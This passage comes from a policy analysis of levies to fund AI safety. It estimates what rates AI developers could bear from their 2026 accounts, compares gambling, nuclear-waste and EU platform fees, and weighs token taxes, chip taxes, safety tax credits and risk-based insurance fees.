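If customers cover half of a levy through higher prices, the highest rate a developer can pay without making a loss nearly doubles. An 11 percent margin on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was worth $1.85 billion, so the company could have paid a levy of $3.7 billion if customers had covered half. The higher prices would have raised its revenue to $18.65 billion, making the levy 20 percent of revenue. In general, a developer with a margin of m could pay a rate of up to 2m/(1 + m).

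The last column is optimistic, because higher prices drive some customers away. Anthropic may find it particularly hard to charge its large customers more. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*), and many customers can leave at any time. However, Anthropic says customers have wanted more computing power than it could supply. Some would probably have paid more, but Anthropic could have charged them more without a levy.

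The 11 percent profit is also an "adjusted" result, which leaves out some costs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) gives adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year, compared with an operating loss of $0.7 billion under standard accounting rules. The adjustments equaled 14 percent of revenue. If they were the same share of revenue in the third quarter, the 11 percent profit would become a 3 percent loss without them.

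### Before and after research

The largest gap in the table is between the rows with and without research. Serving paying customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. Marketing and payments to sales partners reduced this to 66 cents, or about $10.8 billion in total. Research and overheads then cost about $11.4 billion.

Anthropic could pay a 50 percent levy out of the 66 percent while it sold its existing models, but, like the single seller in the earlier example, it would have little reason to train new ones.

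Even a smaller levy of 10 percent, or $1.6 billion, would equal 14 percent of what Anthropic spent on research and overheads. If Anthropic had paid it by cutting all of that spending by the same proportion, its spending on computing for safety would have fallen by about $50 million. The levy would far more than replace that money if the government spent the revenue on safety, but would lower safety spending if the government spent it on something else.

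The accounts suggest that a levy on sales would also give Anthropic somewhat more reason to move chips from serving customers to building stronger models. Each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in $6.80, yet it turned customers away and kept most of its computing power for other uses. Gan infers that Anthropic valued an extra unit of computing power in research above the revenue that unit could have earned. A 10 percent levy on sales would reduce the $6.80 to $6.12 and leave research untaxed. A charge on all computing power would avoid this side effect.

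### How a loss-making developer can bear a levy

Anthropic could plainly have paid a modest levy in the first half of 2026, even though the margin rule implies that a developer with an operating loss cannot pay anything. It had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, and a 10 percent levy would have taken $1.6 billion, just over 1 percent of that. thezvi calculates that its cash flow for the half-year was $3.9 billion. A developer's cash flow can be better than its operating result because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash.

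Investors accept losses because they expect profits later, so having the money does not by itself give them a reason to spend it on a levy. The highest permanent levy they would bear, as a share of revenue, is therefore the present value of all expected profits divided by the present value of all expected revenue.

Suppose a developer earns $5 billion this year and spends $13 billion, then earns $100 billion next year and spends $80 billion, after which its models are obsolete. Investors want a return of 25 percent, so they count next year's money at 80 cents on the dollar. Today's loss of $8 billion and next year's profit of $20 billion are together worth $8 billion, and the two years' revenue is worth $85 billion. The developer could therefore bear a levy of 9.4 percent of revenue in both years, even though it makes a large loss in the first.

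The limit depends heavily on the forecast. If investors expect revenue of $90 billion next year instead of $100 billion, with the same costs, the venture is worth nothing and the limit is zero. Real forecasts move by more than that. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event. A government cannot change the rate every time investors revise their forecasts, so it would have to set the levy well below the limit.

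Anthropic's purchases of computing power make its future margins even harder to predict. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once the hardware arrives. At the third quarter's pace, the company's revenue would be $67 billion a year. Unless sales keep growing quickly, its mid-2026 profits will disappear with or without a levy.

These contracts raise the levy a developer would tolerate in the short run, because it may have to pay for computing power even if it doesn't use it. Suppose a developer has revenue of $70 billion, computing bills of $60 billion that it cannot cancel, and other costs of $20 billion. It loses $10 billion a year but would lose $60 billion if it closed. Unless it went bankrupt to escape its contracts, it would keep selling under a levy of up to $50 billion, or 71 percent of revenue, but nobody would then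 lend it money for another model. Anthropic can end some of its contracts early, including one with SpaceX that it can leave from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so outsiders have to rely on leaks. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) describes OpenAI's plans from late 2025, when it expected to reach annualised revenue of $20 billion by the end of the year. For 2028, it aimed for revenue of at least $100 billion and planned an operating loss of $47 billion. It expected to break even by 2030, on revenue of $200 billion. On those plans, its margin in 2028 would be −47 percent and it could bear no levy, with or without pass-through.

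The plans are already out of date. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The loss may have changed just as much, in either direction, so outsiders cannot work out the company's current margin.

The highest levy OpenAI could bear before research costs is no easier to estimate. If about half of its $15 billion computing bill for 2025 went to research, as other estimates suggest, at least $7.5 billion went to serving users. Subtracting that from annualised year-end revenue of $20 billion leaves 62 percent, which would allow a levy of 77 percent if half of it were passed on to customers. Both percentages are too high, because revenue for the whole year was lower than the year-end rate and the calculation leaves out marketing and payments to partners.

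Whether a levy falls on revenue or on tokens matters for OpenAI because most of ChatGPT's more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025 paid nothing. A revenue levy would not cover their use, while a levy on every token would charge OpenAI for answers that earn it no subscription fee. A token levy would be a much smaller problem for Anthropic, since free access cost it at most an estimated $640 million in computing power in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion.

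Google is harder to assess because it can lose money on an AI model and earn it back elsewhere. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that companies can profit indirectly by using AI internally, for example to aim advertisements more accurately. Imagine a company whose AI division has sales of $10 billion and costs of $20 billion, but whose models add $15 billion to its advertising profits. The division's accounts show a loss of $10 billion and no room for a levy. But AI adds $5 billion to the company's overall profit, so the company would pay a levy of up to 50 percent of AI sales before closing the division.

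Google could also easily pay less by giving its model away with its other products and reporting almost no AI sales. A government could prevent that by charging the levy on all revenue from products that use AI, but this would tax search advertisements and office software, most of whose value may have nothing to do with AI. Stand-alone developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business in which to hide their AI sales, so a levy on AI revenue would fall more heavily on them than on Google.

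The companies are also not fully separate. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude to their customers and compete with it. A levy would need a rule for resold services so that the same sale was not counted at both the cloud company and the developer. If a levy reduced Anthropic's sales by $1 billion, Google would lose something as an investor and a supplier, but might win some of the departing customers.

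## Levies charged in other industries and proposed for AI

Governments charge some industries for the harm they cause or for the cost of supervising them. Britain takes a share of gambling companies' revenue, the United States used to charge nuclear power stations for each unit of electricity, and the European Union bills large online platforms according to how many people use them. A government that taxed AI would have to decide, as these did, what to measure, whom to exempt and how to spend the money.

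### Britain's gambling levy

Before April 2025, gambling companies in Britain chose how much to pay towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Their licences required them to give something every year, but the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, had no power to set the amount. According to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), the four largest operators gave the vast majority of the money, and many others did not pay their fair share. Free-riding would produce this pattern, but large companies may also have given more because they had more to give.

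Some people also suspected the industry of influencing where its money went, which reduced trust in the services it funded. A safety research fund controlled by AI developers could face the same suspicion.

A compulsory levy replaced these contributions on 6 April 2025. Most operators pay a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, the money customers stake minus their winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists the rates.

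| Activity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, machine suppliers and society lotteries | 0.1% |

The government gives two reasons for charging online companies more. Some online products have higher rates of problem gambling, and businesses with premises have higher operating costs. A corrective tax would take account only of the difference in problem gambling. Public health groups objected that people also gamble harmfully in betting shops, but the government said the levy could not simply charge companies for the harm they cause. It did not have enough evidence to work out what gambling costs society, so it looked at the cost of similar health services and aimed to raise £90 million to £100 million a year.

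The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research, mostly through public bodies such as the National Health Service.

An operator's rate depends on its type of licence, so an online casino that protects its customers well pays the same 1.1 percent as one that does not. New Zealand ties its levy a little more closely to harm by setting separate rates for four parts of its gambling industry, partly according to how many people seek help for problems with each. But companies that share a rate can still free-ride on each other's efforts to reduce harm. If five equal AI developers paid a shared rate and one reduced the industry's bill by $10 million through its own safety work, that developer would save only $2 million.

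Small companies also have little protection. The government first proposed to exempt operators with a yield below £500,000, then decided to exempt only those that would owe £10 or less. A bookmaker with a yield of £400,000 therefore pays £2,000 a year instead of nothing. Independent bookmakers had asked for a lower rate, but the government raised the proposed rate for betting shops from 0.4 to 0.5 percent, according to the Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators*.

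The government also dropped a plan to put the four largest operators in a separate category, partly because it might have penalised them for giving more in the past. If AI developers expected a future levy to fall most heavily on companies that already spent a lot on safety, they would have a reason to keep their safety budgets small until the law passed.

Basing the levy on the previous year's revenue means gambling companies don't have to forecast their revenue, but it would work less well for a fast-growing industry, because the levy would be small relative to current revenue. A levy of 1.1 percent on Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have cost it about $51 million in 2026, or 0.3 percent of its revenue in the first six months of that year.

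### The US Nuclear Waste Fund

A levy can raise a lot of money and still fail to achieve its purpose. US law makes the federal government responsible for disposing of spent nuclear fuel and makes the companies that produce it pay. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* describes a one-time fee that power companies owed for fuel used before 7 April 1983, and a quarterly fee on the electricity they generated and sold from then on. The quarterly fee was 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear industry sues DOE over waste fee*, and raised about $750 million a year.

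According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, the waste programme had received $62.9 billion by September 2025, more than half of it from interest and other investment income. It had spent $11.5 billion, including $7.5 billion on Yucca Mountain in Nevada and other work towards a first permanent repository. The remaining $51.4 billion was unspent.

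Reserving the money by law did not guarantee that the government would use it. The United States still has no permanent repository, and most spent fuel remains at the power stations (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Energy*, 2025). The Obama administration suspended work on Yucca Mountain. The first Trump administration requested money to revive the project in the 2018, 2019 and 2020 budgets, but Congress did not approve it.

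The nuclear industry sued to stop the waste fee, and the Department of Energy suspended it in May 2014 under a court order. The fund then held $31 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny nuclear waste fee added up to billions* (2014), and interest has since added about $20 billion. In the 2025 fiscal year, the programme took in almost $2 billion and spent $22 million, more than a third of it from general taxation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent $376 from the fund in June 2025, according to its *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025).

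Letting companies delay payment also left large debts. At the end of 2025, power companies still owed about $2.8 billion in one-time fees and interest for electricity they had generated more than 40 years earlier. A government that let loss-making AI developers postpone a levy might wait a long time to be paid, and some developers might go out of business before paying.

AI safety spending is less likely to be held up in this way, because it can go to many small projects instead of a single site. But a fund could still collect money faster than a government could find qualified researchers or agree on what to support. A law could automatically reduce the levy whenever the fund had too much unspent money.

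### The EU's fee on online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other online harms, imposes a fee on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fee covers the European Commission's costs of supervising them. Each year the Commission estimates its costs for the next year and divides them among the companies, mainly according to their number of users. If it spends less than expected, it deducts the surplus from a later estimate.

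The fee raised €45.2 million in 2023, its first year, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). It raised €58.2 million in 2024 and €54.8 million in 2025. According to its 2026 report, the Commission spent €15.7 million less than planned in 2025, more than a quarter of what it had collected for the year, partly because it recruited new staff later than expected.

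No company has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit in the previous year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (European Commission, 2023) requires the other companies to cover any resulting shortfall. Suppose three platforms with equal numbers of users must cover costs of €50 million. The first makes a loss, the second makes a profit of €20 billion and the third makes a profit of €100 billion. Each would pay €16.7 million without the limit, but with it the first pays nothing, the second pays €10 million and the third pays €40 million.

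The actual bills were similarly uneven. Preliminary figures in Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) showed that Amazon and X would pay nothing in 2023 because they had reported losses for 2022, although Amazon's revenue that year was $514 billion. Snap confirmed that it would also pay nothing. Google's owner, Alphabet, and Meta were together due to pay about €31 million, more than two thirds of the total.

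Applied to AI, this rule would have exempted Anthropic in 2026 because of its loss in 2025. It could exempt the company again in 2027 because the rule uses reported profit, which counts the paper loss on Anthropic's convertible notes. Google would have had to cover part of Anthropic's share. A limit based on operating profit or cash flow would exclude that loss, but companies would have a reason to dispute those figures too.

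Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them on 10 September 2025. The Commission had estimated user numbers with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and had set out its method in an annex to each decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the method was an essential part of the fee and should have been in a general regulation. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. It kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the method.

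Both judgments were under appeal by March 2026, when the Commission counted eleven court cases over the fee. Amazon, which had expected to pay nothing in 2023, was by then challenging its fee for 2025. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), the companies that sued most recently object to how the Commission calculates group-wide profits and counts users. They had all still paid their 2025 fees on time.

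### Whether the levies increased spending

The records show how much each levy raised, but not what companies and governments would have spent without it. Britain's gambling levy raised almost £120 million but also ended the system of voluntary contributions. It added about £70 million if operators would otherwise have given £50 million, but only about £20 million if they would have kept increasing their contributions to £100 million. The second case is possible because the four largest operators had already decided to give more in recent years.

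In the EU, the general budget paid €26.1 million for platform supervision between November 2022 and December 2023. A fee paid for supervision from 2024, when costs reached €45.8 million. Spending might have risen without the fee, since the Commission's enforcement team had already grown from 29 people in March 2023 to 69 in December, while the general budget still paid for everything.

The Commission's accounts also leave out what platforms spend on their own moderators and safety checks. A platform might cut this work because it expects the Commission to find problems, which is the kind of crowding out that matters most for AI. The accounts would then make the gain from supervision look larger than it was.

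These levies are also small compared with what companies earn. The highest gambling rate is 1.1 percent of yield, the EU takes at most 0.05 percent of profit, and the nuclear fee was less than 1 percent of a typical household electricity price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Small bookmakers may still find their levy hard to afford. These examples don't show how AI developers would respond to a 10 percent levy, which would have taken most or all of Anthropic's profit in mid-2026.

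### Taxing tokens or chips

The proposals for AI range from taxes on what developers sell or buy to rewards for what they spend on safety. The table compares them by whether they reward a developer's own safety work, whether they would increase safety spending, and what happens to a developer that makes losses.

| Proposal | Rewards a developer's own safety work | Increases safety spending | If a developer makes losses |
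|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | No | Only if a law directs the money there | It pays unless the law exempts it |
| Chip tax for safety research | No | Yes, if governments keep their existing budgets | It still pays |
| Safety credits with penalties | Yes | Yes, if the credits and penalties work | The credit may have no immediate value |
| 25 percent safety credit | Yes, when spending rises | Yes, unless developers relabel other work | The credit may have no immediate value |
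| Insurance fee that depends on risk | Yes | Yes, if the fees pay for extra research | It still pays |

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens. If a developer charged a customer $1, a 10 percent tax would add ten cents. The country where the customer lives would receive the money, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit. The tax is meant to protect public finances if AI replaces workers who now pay income tax. The money would go to safety only if a government chose to spend it there.

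A levy on tokens would be harder to collect than one on electricity. A kilowatt-hour is the same at every power station, but the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. Models can also generate hidden tokens while they reason. Irwin and colleagues would require cloud companies to check developers' token counts. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of similar models, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two.

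A token tax could penalise some safety work. A model that checks a request for signs of misuse before answering may generate extra tokens, which a flat per-token charge would tax. Companies could also avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers, where the original developer cannot monitor for misuse.

The tax would normally apply whether or not a developer made a profit. But Irwin and colleagues suggest exempting smaller companies and waiting until AI profits are large enough to transform the economy. Until then, a government that followed this advice would have to fund safety work another way.

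Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, and spending the money on safety research. Gilson's article gives no tax rate, but it puts Jones's minimum for safety spending, 1 percent of US GDP, at more than $310 billion a year. If companies bought $600 billion of chips a year, the tax would have to exceed 50 percent to raise that much, even if it didn't reduce purchases. A chip tax could fund a large research programme, but probably not everything Jones recommends.

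Unlike a levy on sales, a chip tax gives developers no reason to move chips from serving customers to research, but it also raises the price of chips for safety research. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, the tax could increase or decrease safety overall. Chip buyers would also pay the tax before earning anything from the chips. At a rate of 10 percent, a developer that bought $10 billion of chips would owe $1 billion even if it never sold any tokens.

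*Taxing AI to serve public good* (O'Neil, 2025) discusses taxes on energy, chips or computing time. It cites a 15 percent fee the United States already charges on sales of certain AI chips to China. It lists safety research as one possible use of the money, alongside electricity grids, worker training, education technology, open-source models and mental health. A law that reserved the money for AI in general could therefore leave very little for safety.

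### Paying developers to spend more on safety

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill in return for spending the government wants to encourage. It costs the government money, but it gives developers a direct reason to do safety work themselves. In the earlier example with two developers and a government, paying part of the developers' costs raised safety more cheaply than having the government do all the extra work.

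*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a credit for AI safety research and incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier version, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel), proposed tax penalties that would increase if developers failed to comply.

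Taking back a tax benefit is a weaker threat than an escalating penalty, because a developer can lose only what it has received. A company that has claimed $50 million in tax benefits risks losing at most $50 million, however much harm its system might cause. The revenue would also shrink as developers became safer, as it would with a safety-linked levy.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Anthropic has roughly estimated that safety received about 6 percent of its research computing, so other research received about 16 times as much, near the low end of that range.

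In *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a simpler incentive, a 25 percent tax credit for research into AI safety and security. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

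The two-page proposal does not make clear whether the credit would cover a developer's whole safety budget or only the increase. If a developer raised its budget from $100 million to $110 million, it would receive $27.5 million if the credit covered the whole budget and $2.5 million if it covered only the increase. Covering the whole budget would cost the government much more than the extra research was worth, unless the developer would otherwise have cut its budget. It would also pay the same developer about $25 million for raising its budget by one dollar.

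The second version costs less but gives developers a weak incentive, because extra spending this year raises the baseline for next year. Suppose a developer whose budget grows every year spends an extra $10 million this year only. Its credit rises by $2.5 million this year and falls by the same amount next year. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the overall gain is about $0.2 million, or 2 percent of the extra spending.

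Both versions also reward uneven spending. A developer that spends $100 million every year receives nothing. If it alternates between $50 million and $150 million, it spends the same on average but receives at least $25 million every second year. Comparing each year's spending with a fixed baseline, or with an average over several years, would reduce this problem.

The credit could also pay for relabelled work. It covers eight broad areas, including fairness, data privacy and how well people and AI work together, and some of that research also improves ordinary products. Anthropic spent $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If it had reclassified a tenth of that as safety work, it could have claimed a $590 million increase in safety spending, worth almost $150 million in credit, without doing anything new. The US tax authorities would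 need a definition of safety research that they could check claims against.

The duty to publish would let other developers benefit from research that taxpayers helped fund, although the proposal allows companies to withhold sensitive details. The duty could also discourage some developers from applying for the credit. A developer that spent $10 million on a project could receive a credit of at most $2.5 million, so it would give up the credit if keeping the results secret was worth more than that. This is most likely for research that also makes models more capable.

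Tax credits have another weakness in an industry where leading companies make losses, because a developer with no taxable profit has no tax bill to reduce. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation does not mention cash refunds or letting developers save the credit for a profitable year. Without either, the credit would help Google, which has large profits from other businesses, more than a stand-alone developer with the same safety budget. Cash refunds would solve this problem but make false claims more tempting.

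### Insurance fees that depend on risk

A government could also require developers to insure against large accidents, charge each one according to its risk, and use the fees to fund safety research. If the insurance covers $50 billion in damage and experts estimate that a developer has a 0.2 percent chance of causing it in a given year, the annual fee would be $100 million. If better precautions reduced the chance to 0.12 percent, the fee would fall to $60 million, so the developer would have a reason to spend up to $40 million a year on those precautions.

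The fund could match what developers give to research that benefits all of them. In the earlier example, a $10 million testing programme was worth $6 million to each of three developers. If the fund paid half, any one of them would gain by paying the remaining $5 million, though each would still prefer that another developer pay. Matching would add less to total safety spending if developers simply moved money from their own safety teams to the shared projects.

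Fees spent on research would not be available to compensate victims. A government that promised to cover $50 billion of damage from an accident would have to keep the fees in reserve or rely on taxpayers. Spending the fees on research makes sense only if the government accepts the risk that taxpayers will have to pay for the damage.

Insurance would have to be compulsory, because a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one. A loss-making developer would owe the same fee as a profitable one with the same risk. The fee could force it out of the market, but exempting it would remove the safety incentive for a company that might be tempted to neglect safety to save money.

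The hardest part would be agreeing on the risk. If one expert put the chance of a $50 billion accident at 0.02 percent and another at 2 percent, the fee could be $10 million or $1 billion. Online platforms have gone to court over much smaller bills based on user numbers, which are far easier to estimate than the chance of an accident that has never happened. A government could begin by charging for the risk of more common failures, such as security breaches, for which insurers can compare predictions with actual claims. That would give developers a reason to prevent those failures, but would do little to price the risk of a catastrophe.
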